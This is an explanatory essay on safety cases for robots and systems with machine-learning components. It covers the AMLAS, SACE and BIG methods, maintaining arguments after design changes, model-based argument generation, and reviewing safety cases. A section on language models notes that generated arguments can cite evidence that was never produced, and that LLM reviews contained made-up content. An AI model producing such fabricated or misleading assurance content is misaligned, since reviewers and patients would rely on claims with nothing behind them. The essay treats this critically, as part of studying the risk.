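Some robots depend on machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from the examples they are trained on. A posture detector trained on thermal recordings, for instance, contains no written rule for what "stable" means that reviewers could check. Researchers at the University of York have developed two linked methods for arguing that systems with learned components are safe.

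*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system and divides the top claim in two: the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and it remains sufficiently safe outside that context. For a mammography robot, the context might be an adult in a hospital wheelchair, wearing a standard gown, in a room between 20 and 24 degrees. A patient who arrives with a heated blanket is outside that context, so the manufacturer has to show that the robot detects this and responds with as little risk as possible, perhaps by staying still and prompting the radiographer to take over.

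A team has to decide what risk is acceptable before using SACE, because the method relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". SACE supplies safety requirements for each part of the system, and the requirements for learned parts then feed into the second method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a pattern for its part of the argument. The posture detector in the table is an invented example.

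| AMLAS stage | For a posture detector |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | The robot must not lift an unsteady patient, so the detector must report "stable" only when she is |
| 2. Requirements | The detector wrongly reports "stable" for at most 2 per cent of unsteady patients, whatever their build or clothing |
| 3. Data | The team collects thermal recordings of steady and unsteady people like the intended patients |
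| 4. Learning | Developers train several models, record their decisions and choose the best |
| 5. Verification | Other people test that model on recordings the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | The team installs the model in the robot and tests it with the real cameras and interlocks |

The first-stage requirement is not specific to machine learning and would apply equally to a nurse or a pressure mat. The second stage turns it into something the team can measure on a model.

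The 2 per cent comes from the acceptable risk. Suppose the hospital accepts one lift of an unsteady patient in 10,000 sessions. A patient is unsteady at the moment of the check in 1 session in 20, and the radiographer notices nine out of ten of the detector's mistakes. If *x* is the proportion of unsteady patients whom the detector wrongly passes:

1/20 × *x* × 1/10 = 1/10,000

*x* = 2 per cent

The share of mistakes the radiographer is assumed to notice also needs evidence. Hawkins and colleagues warn in AMLAS about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If the radiographer relies on the screen and notices only half of the mistakes, the detector's limit drops to 0.4 per cent.

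AMLAS always calls for requirements on both performance and robustness. Performance is how well the model does, and robustness is whether it still does well when its input differs from the training examples. A single performance figure is rarely enough. A detector that reports "unsteady" for everybody meets the 2 per cent limit, but it would stop the robot from lifting anyone. The team therefore also needs a limit on how many steady patients the detector wrongly reports as unsteady.

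### Data and tests for the posture detector

The training recordings largely determine what the model learns, so AMLAS treats them almost as a specification. They have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balanced data with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. The model had impressive results, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in its data were male. A robotics laboratory could easily make a similar mistake by recording its own staff, who are likely to be younger and stronger than the patients the robot will work near.

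Completeness becomes harder to achieve as conditions multiply. For a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A posture detector for five body shapes, four chairs, four kinds of clothing, three room temperatures and three imaging views has 720. The team probably can't record them all, but it can list the missing ones and explain why each gap is acceptable.

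Accuracy depends on who decides that a recorded patient was "stable". In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by resolving their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels. Two physiotherapists could well disagree about whether a patient who sways slightly is stable, and the detector would learn from their labels.

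The verification recordings, by contrast, are meant to find realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding them from the developers, who could otherwise correct the model for those particular cases without solving the general problem. The recordings might come from another hospital.

By the earlier calculation, the detector must judge 149 independent cases without a mistake before the team can be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly passes fewer than 2 per cent of unsteady patients. For 0.4 per cent, it must judge 748. Every case has to involve an unsteady person, and 149 frames of one person swaying count as roughly one case. The team can't ask frail patients to fall over for a recording, so it may have to record healthy volunteers in a harness and then justify treating their movements as similar to those of patients.

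Mathematical proofs can provide limited evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small change to every pixel in a particular image won't alter the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a result means little until someone translates it into real conditions. For example, a proof about tiny temperature differences doesn't show that the detector works when there is a blanket.

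*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, gives an idea of the effort needed to gather evidence for a learned component. It counts 34 items of safety evidence from the AMLAS process for one component of one function.

### Monitoring the detector in use

Conditions may change after the robot enters service. The hospital might buy thicker gowns, or a hot summer might reduce the contrast between a patient's body and the room. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the manufacturer has to plan monitoring separately, for example as part of collecting the information from use that ISO 14971 already requires.

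A learned detector is harder to monitor than a motor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that switch to a conventional alternative when a component performs badly. It notes that poor performance is difficult to detect in an image classifier because the correct answer isn't available for comparison during use.

The robot can use indirect signs instead. If MammoBot's wrist sensors register a sudden change in load while the detector reports "stable", one of them is probably wrong. Habli and colleagues describe another technique, which scores each new input by how closely it resembles the training data, since models make more mistakes on unusual cases. If the score is low, the robot could show it to the radiographer and require her to check the patient's posture herself.

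Staff can also look for trends. If the detector reports "unsteady" in 5 per cent of sessions in spring and 1 per cent in July, either the patients have become steadier or the detector has become worse. The safety case should specify who checks these figures, how often, and what change would make the hospital stop using the robot.

### What the BIG argument adds

Habli and colleagues make SACE and AMLAS two layers of a larger structure, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which adds an ethical argument above the system and, where necessary, an argument about general-purpose AI models below it.

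The ethical argument concerns whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Checking this can reveal a problem that an average conceals. Suppose the posture detector wrongly passes 1 per cent of unsteady patients of average build, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and 11 per cent of larger patients, who make up the rest. The average is 2 per cent, so the detector meets its requirement even though larger patients face 11 times the risk of a mistake. A good AMLAS analysis might catch this by setting a limit for each group. The BIG argument makes fairness a separate claim that somebody has to support.

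One of the paper's examples is a robot that helps people dress at home. Because its user may be partly undressed, the robot also controls the curtains, lights and heating, and a remote support team can monitor it. Its engineers therefore have to decide what the robot should do when, for example, an instruction to open the curtains conflicts with protecting the user's privacy. Habli and colleagues describe a method for turning such concerns into precise rules and checking the rules for conflicts. The example covers how to find the requirements but does not include a safety case for the robot.

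A stronger example is software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. One hazard was a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The original model recommended changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35 per cent of cases, whereas clinicians treating the same patients had made changes that large in only 3 per cent.

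The researchers added a penalty to the training formula. The penalty was zero for dose changes up to 0.75 and grew as changes exceeded that threshold. They also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases. A reader can trace the harm to the patient to a threshold, a term in an equation and a measured result.

The result is encouraging, but 8 per cent is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the evaluation used records of past patients. A penalty makes dangerous recommendations less likely but does not rule them out. A guard that blocked any change above 0.75 would do so, though it might also prevent the occasional large change that a patient needs.

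For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the evidence comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Habli and colleagues regard argument templates for these models as preliminary. They also argue that safety depends on context, so the maker of a robot that uses a language model to understand speech couldn't rely on the model developer's tests alone. Those tests may show that the model refuses to help with weapons, but not that it recognises a faint "stop" from a patient in pain. AMLAS doesn't fill this gap, because *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on conventional machine learning.

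### Learned controllers in surgical and assistive robots

Unlike a learned detector, which only informs the robot's decisions, a learned controller makes them. Recent work has produced useful parts of a safety argument for such controllers in clinical robots, but the examples here fall short of a complete argument. Habli and colleagues call for more case studies of actual AI systems.

*SSP* (2026) describes a controller for surgical tasks such as suturing. A learned policy generates the movements, and a separate filter overrides it when the robot is about to leave a defined safe region. The filter uses a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that restricts movement more tightly as the robot nears the region's boundary.

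A simple rule of this kind might limit an instrument's speed towards an artery to twice the remaining distance per second. The instrument could approach at 20 millimetres per second when it is 10 millimetres from the boundary and at 2 millimetres per second when it is 1 millimetre away, and it would have to stop at the boundary. The surgeon gets the learned policy's dexterity for most of the task, and the engineers have a short formula to verify.

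The filter works like the cat's whiskers, except that it can slow or redirect the instrument instead of cutting the power. A safety case would need similar claims about the filter. The hardest to support is probably that the boundary is in the right place, because tissue moves as the patient breathes and the surgeon pulls on it. If the camera's estimate of the artery's position is off by 3 millimetres, the filter protects the wrong region, even though the mathematical guarantee still holds. The argument also has to show that the instrument can stop safely halfway through a stitch.

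*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. Its example is a delivery vehicle that navigates to its destination. The next step is a demonstration on a physical robot, which will require evidence that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real world.

Adapting AMLAS to reinforcement learning has exposed a difficulty that would matter for a robotic walker. AMLAS deals with data before learning, but a reinforcement learning controller generates much of its data while it learns, and the reward influences which situations it explores. Developers who reward a simulated walker for getting people to their feet quickly could collect plenty of data on strong, confident patients and very little on those who hesitate halfway up.

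## Keeping the argument in step with the design models

A team gathers the evidence for a safety case from one version of its robot. If it later fits a new gripper, raises a speed limit or moves a step in the workflow, some of that evidence may no longer apply. The team then has to find out which hazards, requirements, claims and tests the change affects, which is difficult in a long document. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

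For *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce about why updates go wrong. Some changes look too minor to matter, and others have knock-on effects that nobody can trace, often because the original author never wrote down an assumption.

A claim in a safety case can also become false without any change to the design. Kelly and McDermid's example is a buzzer in British trains that warns the driver about a signal. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and any claim that relies on them heeding it is then false. Similarly, a radiographer who has pressed "confirm" a thousand times might start pressing it without thinking, which could undermine MammoBot's safety case.

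### Following one change by hand

Kelly and McDermid use the GSN diagram to trace what depends on what. Engineers put a cross on the element that has changed, then follow the arrows. A cross on a goal or solution spreads up to the goals it supports, down to whatever supports it, and sideways to its context. A cross on a context spreads to the element it is attached to and everything beneath that element.

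Suppose nurses find the cup-handing arm too slow, and the hospital asks the manufacturer to raise its speed limit from 100 to 150 millimetres per second. The top goal's context includes the old limit, so every part of the argument gets a cross. The crosses mark only possible damage, so the engineers have to examine each one.

The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the time the robot takes to recognise "stop" and *a* is its braking rate. With invented values of 0.35 seconds for *t* and 1,000 millimetres per second squared for *a*, the arm at its old speed travelled 35 millimetres before braking and 5 millimetres while braking, a total of 40 millimetres. At the new speed it travels 52.5 millimetres before braking and 11.25 millimetres while braking, a total of about 64 millimetres.

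| Part of the argument | Effect of the higher speed | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy: argue from stopping distance | None | Keep, and record why |
| Goal: the arm stops within 50 millimetres | It now needs about 64 | No longer true |
| Solution: stop-command test report | The tests stopped at 100 millimetres per second | Repeat at 150 |
| Goal: contact at this speed causes no injury | The moving arm has 2.25 times the energy | Measure the forces again |
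| Top goal: no injury after "stop" | Two of its supports have failed | Repair the argument |

Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team can repair the argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the context or finding more evidence. The team can also change the design. Here, the engineers could keep the 50-millimetre limit by making the robot recognise the word in 0.25 seconds, or they could allow the higher speed only when the gripper is well away from the patient.

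Either repair may damage something else. A faster speech recogniser may miss a quiet "stop", and a speed limit that depends on distance needs a sensor that can be wrong. The engineers therefore have to treat the repair as a new change and follow its crosses too. Once they have chosen a repair, they work down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence, restating goals where necessary.

Writing down why an element needs no change is just as important. Otherwise, the next engineer can't tell whether somebody considered the element and cleared it or overlooked it.

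The diagram doesn't show every dependency. GSN has no arrow from one piece of evidence to another, so a team that fits a heavier gripper has to remember that the force measurements and the braking tests both used the old one. The team also has to go back to the hazard analysis, because the new gripper may trap fingers in a way the old one couldn't. No existing element will get a cross for an unlisted hazard.

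### Arguments that survive a change

Kelly and McDermid recommend leaving a margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone, between what a goal requires and what the evidence shows. The cup-handing arm originally stopped in 40 millimetres and the limit was 50, so its speed could have risen to about 120 millimetres per second and the arm would still have stopped within the limit.

They also recommend supporting important goals in more than one way. In their example, a nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis software. The tests still support the claim, with time to spare, so the engineers can correct the flaw and rerun the analysis without withdrawing the claim. If the new figure is 2.9 seconds, they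 have to restate one goal and cite the new results, but the goals above it don't change.

Following crosses by hand is slow, so Kelly and McDermid built the rules into a program. It prompts the engineer about every possible effect but can't determine which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid considered such help vital for all but trivially simple arguments.

### What a program needs in order to follow the links

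In an ordinary GSN diagram, "Stop-command test report" is just a label, so a program can't open the report or detect that someone replaced it last week. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, represents an argument as data that programs can read. The data includes the claims and the links between them, the engineering documents the claims rely on, and the terms they use. SACM can store arguments written in GSN or in Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

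An SACM element for a document can record its type, its location and a short query, such as "Is every measured stopping distance below 50 millimetres?" A program can run the query and, if the answer is "no", mark the goals that depend on the document.

A program can use the same data to help write the argument, by taking a pattern containing a claim such as "The risk from {hazard} is acceptable" and filling it in from the hazard table. In *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering* (2021), Yan, Foster and Habli reviewed the methods then available and found that each had a drawback. Filling in patterns could produce a complete argument, but in one leading tool people had to update the list of which data went where whenever a hazard changed. Querying the design models kept the argument up to date automatically but covered only its lower part, because hazards are usually recorded in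 spreadsheets outside the models. Deriving the claims by mathematical proof was the most rigorous method but required specialists. They also noted that industry had made little use of SACM.

### An underwater robot with a generated argument

Yan, Foster and colleagues tried to close these gaps in *Model-based Generation of Hazard-driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases* (2022). Their robot does underwater maintenance, and the main hazard is colliding with equipment. A safety component called the Last Response Engine switches the robot between four modes: operator control, normal automatic running, high caution and collision avoidance. The researchers used an existing model of the component in RoboChart, a version of UML state machines for robots. RoboChart diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning, so software can check them.

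One requirement was that the operator can take control from any automatic mode. The program read this requirement from the hazard spreadsheet and searched the diagram for modes in which the operator was not in control. It found three, wrote a claim for each, and cited the transition that hands control back as evidence. If a designer adds a fifth mode and forgets that transition, the next run will produce a claim with no evidence.

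The program also wrote a formal statement that the operator control mode is reachable, for testing by a model checker, which is software that searches a model's possible behaviour for violations. People still had to start that check by hand. They had also done the hazard analysis, worded the spreadsheet using fixed templates and designed the pattern and the queries.

These checks are weaker than the requirement. "Reachable" means that at least one route leads to operator control, and the query checks only a transition's trigger and destination. If someone added a condition that the robot must first slow down, the claim as worded would still pass, even though the operator might not get control when they needed it.

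### ACCESS and checks during operation

Several of the same researchers helped develop ACCESS, a method that puts the safety case at the centre of the whole development (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024). It has seven steps, from planning the safety case to re-evaluating it while the robot runs. The main example in *ACCESS* is again an underwater vehicle with a Last Response Engine.

In one check, the safety case cites a spreadsheet of failure rates for the power supply of a proximity sensor. A rule attached to the citation works out what share of the safety-related failure rate is either harmless on its own or caught by a protective mechanism. The rates, in failures per billion hours, add up to 129, of which 8.5 remain dangerous:

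1 − 8.5/129 ≈ 93 per cent

The result meets the target of 90 per cent, so the evidence is still valid. The largest contributor is a microcontroller whose memory has error correction. If an engineer removed the correction to save money, the microcontroller's dangerous failures would rise from 1 to 100, the result would drop to about 17 per cent, and the program would report that the design misses its target. An engineer working from a printed report might not learn of the change for months.

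Someone also has to check the rules. According to the paper's text, one rule examines transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code fetches t4, t6 and t7. In a real project, such an error could leave a transition unchecked while the program reported success.

Wei and colleagues also had three engineers each develop the same two subsystems, a power supply unit and a navigation unit.

| Way of working | Power supply unit | Navigation unit |
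| --- | --- | --- |
| Text documents only | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| General modelling tools | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| The ACCESS software | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

The differences are large, and the engineer who used only text did less, because the last two steps require models. But only one engineer tried each way of working, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the engineer. The experiment also measured time, not the quality of the arguments. For the power supply unit, checking the engineering documents took 180 minutes by hand, while the engineer with the ACCESS software spent one minute, which is long enough to run a check but not to consider whether it is the right one.

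The last two steps of ACCESS turn parts of the safety case into a form that software can re-evaluate during operation. In the demonstration, the software checked every 50 milliseconds whether the obstacle sensor's readings were within their valid range. A reading outside the range made that part of the argument invalid, and the vehicle could respond by moving to a safe state. The demonstration used simulated data because the vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials.

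A range check catches sensor readings outside the valid range, but it would miss a reading of 40 metres for an obstacle 4 metres away, since both distances are valid. For a robot near patients, the response to an invalid safety case would also need more thought. Wei and colleagues give a complete halt as an example of a safe state, but a walker that halts may leave a patient half standing.

### Aircraft collision avoidance at the German Aerospace Center

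The underwater examples begin with a finished hazard table. In *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) keep the design, the STPA results and the GSN argument in one model. The model is written in SysML, a modelling language related to UML that describes whole systems. Their example is a simplified system that warns pilots about other aircraft.

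Once analysts have entered their STPA results, a program generates an argument with six levels: losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions, the scenarios that could cause them and the measures against those scenarios. Ahlbrecht and colleagues adapted Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's scheme, which left some difficult steps as unsupported assumptions. The adapted scheme pairs every assumption with an activity that would justify it. For example, a peer review would justify the assumption that the analysts found every way in which a warning could be unsafe.

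The software then checks for assumptions without a justification, activities that nobody has carried out and goals without support. In the demonstration, it marked the peer review with an error because the review was adequate as planned but hadn't happened yet. Such reminders are useful when an argument has hundreds of boxes.

People still perform the STPA, decide whether a review would be enough to justify an assumption, and tick a box when the review is done. The software can't detect whether the review was careful. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation may create a false sense of confidence, particularly as the safety case grows and people rely on it more. Their tools could already detect that a design change affected the STPA, but they left it to future work to pass that warning on to the safety argument.

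### A mobile robot with proofs attached

Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) took a more mathematical approach in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*. They used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, to link the claims in an argument about a mobile ground robot directly to theorems.

The researchers built the argument in three stages. The first stage's model contained only one fact, whether the robot had caused harm, and one movement, which changed nothing, so it followed directly that the robot never causes harm. The proof was correct, but the researchers said that the argument was "not anywhere near a compelling or meaningful one".

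In the second stage, the robot moves between locations that may be free or occupied, and "harm" now means that something else is in the robot's location. The third stage adds planned routes and emergency braking. At each stage, the researchers proved that anything the robot can do in the new model matches something the previous model allowed, so the earlier safety guarantees carry over without new proofs. Guarantees that the robot will get something done, such as reaching its destination, don't carry over, and people have to restate them by hand.

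This way of handling change is attractive because it shows exactly which claims still hold. But each theorem depends on an assumption about the surroundings. In the third stage, nothing may enter the stretch of route that the robot needs for braking. If a patient steps into it from behind a curtain, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that a separate argument, perhaps based on simulations and tests, must show that the model matches the real robot and its surroundings.

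### How close this work comes to patients

None of these systems touches a patient. Foster also worked on the two underwater demonstrations and the Isabelle one, so the demonstrations come from a small group of researchers at York and its partners.

The French ROMEO2 project, which developed a humanoid robot to assist older people, came closer. Researchers automated part of the robot's failure analysis under ISO 13482. In this kind of analysis, engineers add each part's possible failures to a model, and a program works out which ones lead to a hazard. This saves work whenever a part changes. The results provide evidence for a safety case, but somebody still has to write the argument. ISO 13482 also excludes medical robots, so the maker of a walker like MIRAS would have to redo at least some of the reasoning against other standards.

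Nothing technical obviously prevents using the same methods on a robot that works with patients. The MIRAS team's state machine was similar in kind to the underwater robot's diagram. A query could check that every state in which the robot bears a patient's weight has a transition to "hold still" when someone presses stop, and none that lets go of the patient. If a designer later added a state for turning round in a bathroom, the query would cover it at the next run.

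Links to the patient are harder to keep current, because the team cannot learn from querying a state machine that the hospital has started to admit heavier patients or that night staff now take longer to arrive. The team could record patient weights and staff response times in a spreadsheet that the safety case cites, but a person would have to update it.

### Language models that draft and review arguments

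The methods above fill in fixed patterns from structured data. A large language model can start from ordinary documents, but its output is much harder to predict.

In an early test, described in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) asked GPT-4 to produce safety cases for three systems, including an X-ray machine, and compared them with published ones. She reported moderate accuracy and high semantic similarity, meaning that the generated text said much the same thing as the original. She also warned that the model might invent facts and answer the same question differently each time.

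Similarity is a weak measure for this purpose. "The interlock blocks every early exposure" and "The interlock blocks nearly every early exposure" are very similar sentences, but an early exposure that isn't blocked could injure someone. A published safety case also isn't the only correct one, so a model could lose marks for a sound argument with a different structure.

Yu and colleagues instead used four language models to review GSN arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put the rules into the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models' reviews identified and described some real problems, but they also contained made-up content and advice too general to be of much use. Yu and colleagues concluded that people were still needed to refine the reviews.

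They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review can do well on all three and still miss the one goal that has no evidence behind it. A safety team would learn more by planting known faults in an argument and counting how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rankings are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

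Research has continued along both lines. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies document-retrieving language model agents to an industrial case under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) studies automatic scoring of defeaters (specific reasons to doubt an argument) written by language models. Good results in cybersecurity may not carry over to an argument about a patient's balance, which rests on different evidence.

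A US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically. Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA quote the roadmap in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They were sceptical enough to investigate whether there was "any science behind the buzz".

### Well-formed arguments with nothing behind them

Suppose a language model drafts a branch for the X-ray lock. The goal is "Radiographers do not override the lock under time pressure", the strategy is "Argue from observed use", and the solution is "Usability study report, section 4". The boxes and arrows all follow the rules of GSN, so a program that checks those rules will accept the branch even if nobody ever did a usability study.

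A link to the actual file would show if a report were missing, but not if it covered an earlier version of the screen or a study in which nobody was in a hurry. Someone has to open section 4 and check whether it supports the claim above it. People write empty arguments too, as the MIRAS goal about the emergency stop showed, but a language model can produce several hundred fluently worded boxes in minutes, and a tired reviewer may mistake the fluency for care.

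Drafting by machine may also remove useful effort. Bloomfield (2025), a specialist in assurance cases at City St George's, University of London, asks in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* whether people write good ones despite the struggle or because of it. If an engineer would discover that the two-second wait is too short only by trying to justify it, a tool that supplies a plausible justification saves an hour but leaves the hazard in place. Engineers now have to justify using AI, but Bloomfield also expects the burden of proof to shift, so they may eventually have to justify not using it.

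A team can get much of the benefit at lower risk by letting the model propose goals, look for missing assumptions and list the claims that a design change might affect, but not attach evidence. Every new goal would then stay marked as undeveloped until a named engineer had read the report and attached it as evidence.

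## Judging whether a safety case is convincing

Even when engineers have attached real evidence to every goal, someone else has to decide whether to believe the argument. This reviewer may be a regulator's assessor, a hospital's clinical safety officer or an engineer from another project. The reviewer can sensibly start by understanding the top claim, then trace the hazards, test the reasoning, check the evidence and finally look for reasons the argument could be wrong. Reading test reports takes the longest, so it is best to find out beforehand which claims depend on them.

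### Reviewing a short argument

The following argument is invented. It concerns a robot whose two arms support a seated patient during an X-ray.

- Top goal: "The robot holds patients safely."
- Context: "Hazard log, version 3."
- Strategy: "Argue that the team has dealt with every hazard in the log."
- First lower goal: "The arms do not drop the patient." The evidence is a report that the arms held a 14-kilogram weight for ten minutes.
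- Second lower goal: "The arms do not press too hard." The evidence is a certificate that they meet the contact limits for collaborative industrial robots.
- Third lower goal: "Staff can free the patient in an emergency." The evidence is a drawing of the release button.

Every goal has evidence, and a busy reader might well approve it.

#### Understand the claim and its limits

The top goal doesn't specify which patients the robot can hold, for how long, or what counts as "safely". A reviewer can try rewriting it until two people would agree on how to tell whether it is true. One version is "The risk of injury is acceptable on the hospital's scale when the robot supports a seated adult for up to ten minutes, with two members of staff nearby." If the hospital's X-ray sessions often last 15 minutes, the reviewer can pause the review until the team changes the claim or the robot.

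#### Trace every hazard

The reviewer then traces each entry in the hazard log to a goal and its evidence. Version 3 has no goal for one of the four hazards it lists, moving while the patient is unsteady. The other three are dropping her, pressing too hard, and failing to release her.

The log may also be incomplete, so the reviewer should compare it with incident reports from similar machines and ask who took part in the analysis. In this case, nobody considered a patient who panics and struggles against the supports.

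#### Test each step of reasoning

At each step, the reviewer supposes that all the lower goals are true and asks whether the goal above could still be false. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three assertions an author can make by drawing an arrow in a GSN diagram: that the lower claims are enough to support the higher one, that the context is appropriate, or that the evidence is enough to support its claim. A reviewer can therefore check the diagram arrow by arrow.

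The arms might never drop a patient by themselves, and staff might always be able to free her. But if the arms spring open when a nurse presses the button, the patient could fall, and the top goal would be false even though all three lower goals were true.

#### Check the evidence

Hawkins and colleagues want evidence to be trustworthy and appropriate for the claim. The certificate may be trustworthy, but it is inappropriate because the industrial limits concern accidental contact, not a ten-minute hold. The drawing shows only that a button exists.

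The load test is more relevant, but it used a stationary weight. Suppose the patient faints, and the 14 kilograms that the arms carry drop 5 centimetres before the arms begin to stop them. If they drop another 5 centimetres while stopping, the average stopping force is about 275 newtons, twice the 137 newtons needed to hold the weight still. The reviewer also has to check that the team tested the current version of the arms, had a sound rule for what counted as a pass, and copied the results correctly.

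#### Look for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Hawkins separates defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. A report that the same arms sagged during a power cut at another hospital rebuts the claim that they don't drop patients. Pointing out that the arms were tested with a hanging weight, which can't faint as a patient can, undercuts the claim. The arms may still be strong enough, but the test is no longer much evidence that they are.

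A reviewer could look for defeaters forever, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest concentrating on gaps in the evidence, which they call assurance deficits, because evidence against a claim may lie there. If nobody has cut the power during a load test, the reviewer should ask how likely the arms would be to fail such a test. The author may be able to answer a defeater, for example by showing that the other hospital's arms had no brakes, and the reviewer can then challenge that answer.

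#### Repair the argument

The team adopts the reviewer's top claim, adds the panicking patient to the log and rewrites the lower goals.

| Repaired goal | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| "The arms keep supporting the patient if she slumps or the power fails." | Tests with a falling weight and with the power cut |
| "Ten minutes in the supports does not damage her skin or restrict her circulation." | Pressure measurements on people like the intended patients, interpreted by a clinician |
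| "Two members of staff can free her within 20 seconds without dropping her, even if she struggles." | Timed trials in which one person supports a volunteer while the other releases the arms |
| "The arms do not move while she is unsteady." | None yet |

The reviewer still can't accept the safety case, because one goal has no evidence and the team hasn't run most of the tests. The safety case looks less finished than the original, but the hospital now knows what it would be relying on.

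### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. An engineer who has to support the claim "The arms do not drop the patient" will naturally think of a test that the arms should pass.

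According to the abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Regulators may also be affected if they adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their opponents.

Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases cause confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A participant in another discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and saw no difference in how assessors worked and no systematic bias.

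These replies make it less likely that safety cases are uniquely vulnerable to confirmation bias, but they rest on personal experience, and people are poor at noticing their own bias. The replies also concern assessors more than authors. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection, although all three work on safety cases. They reject the common criticism that people write safety cases only at the end of development, because this isn't always true.

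The practical way to judge a safety case is to make somebody responsible for finding fault with it. For a robot that holds a patient, this could be a nurse who gets credit for every way she finds to make the robot drop a mannequin.

### The Nimrod inquiry

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

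Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite this inquiry. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss and described a "culture of paper safety". The page describes a workplace where people spend their time writing elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe.

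Hawkins points instead to Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Haddon-Cave also found that people understood the purpose of safety cases but had little practical guidance on writing them.

The two readings are compatible, because a good safety case might have exposed the danger, while a bad one may be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have kept looking for hazards. The inquiry is strong evidence that an organisation can complete the whole process without finding the main hazards, but it examined only one failure, so it can't show how often this happens.

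### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research into whether safety cases are worth the money and effort. The main review, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

Serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of robots with and without safety cases. Suppose patient-support robots without safety cases seriously injure someone in 1 session in 10,000, and safety cases halve that rate. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 sessions with each group of robots. If each clinic ran 500 sessions a year, each group would need about 940 clinics for a year.

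The robots, hospitals and engineers in the two groups would also have to be similar. Few companies publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same robot twice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, for much the same reasons.

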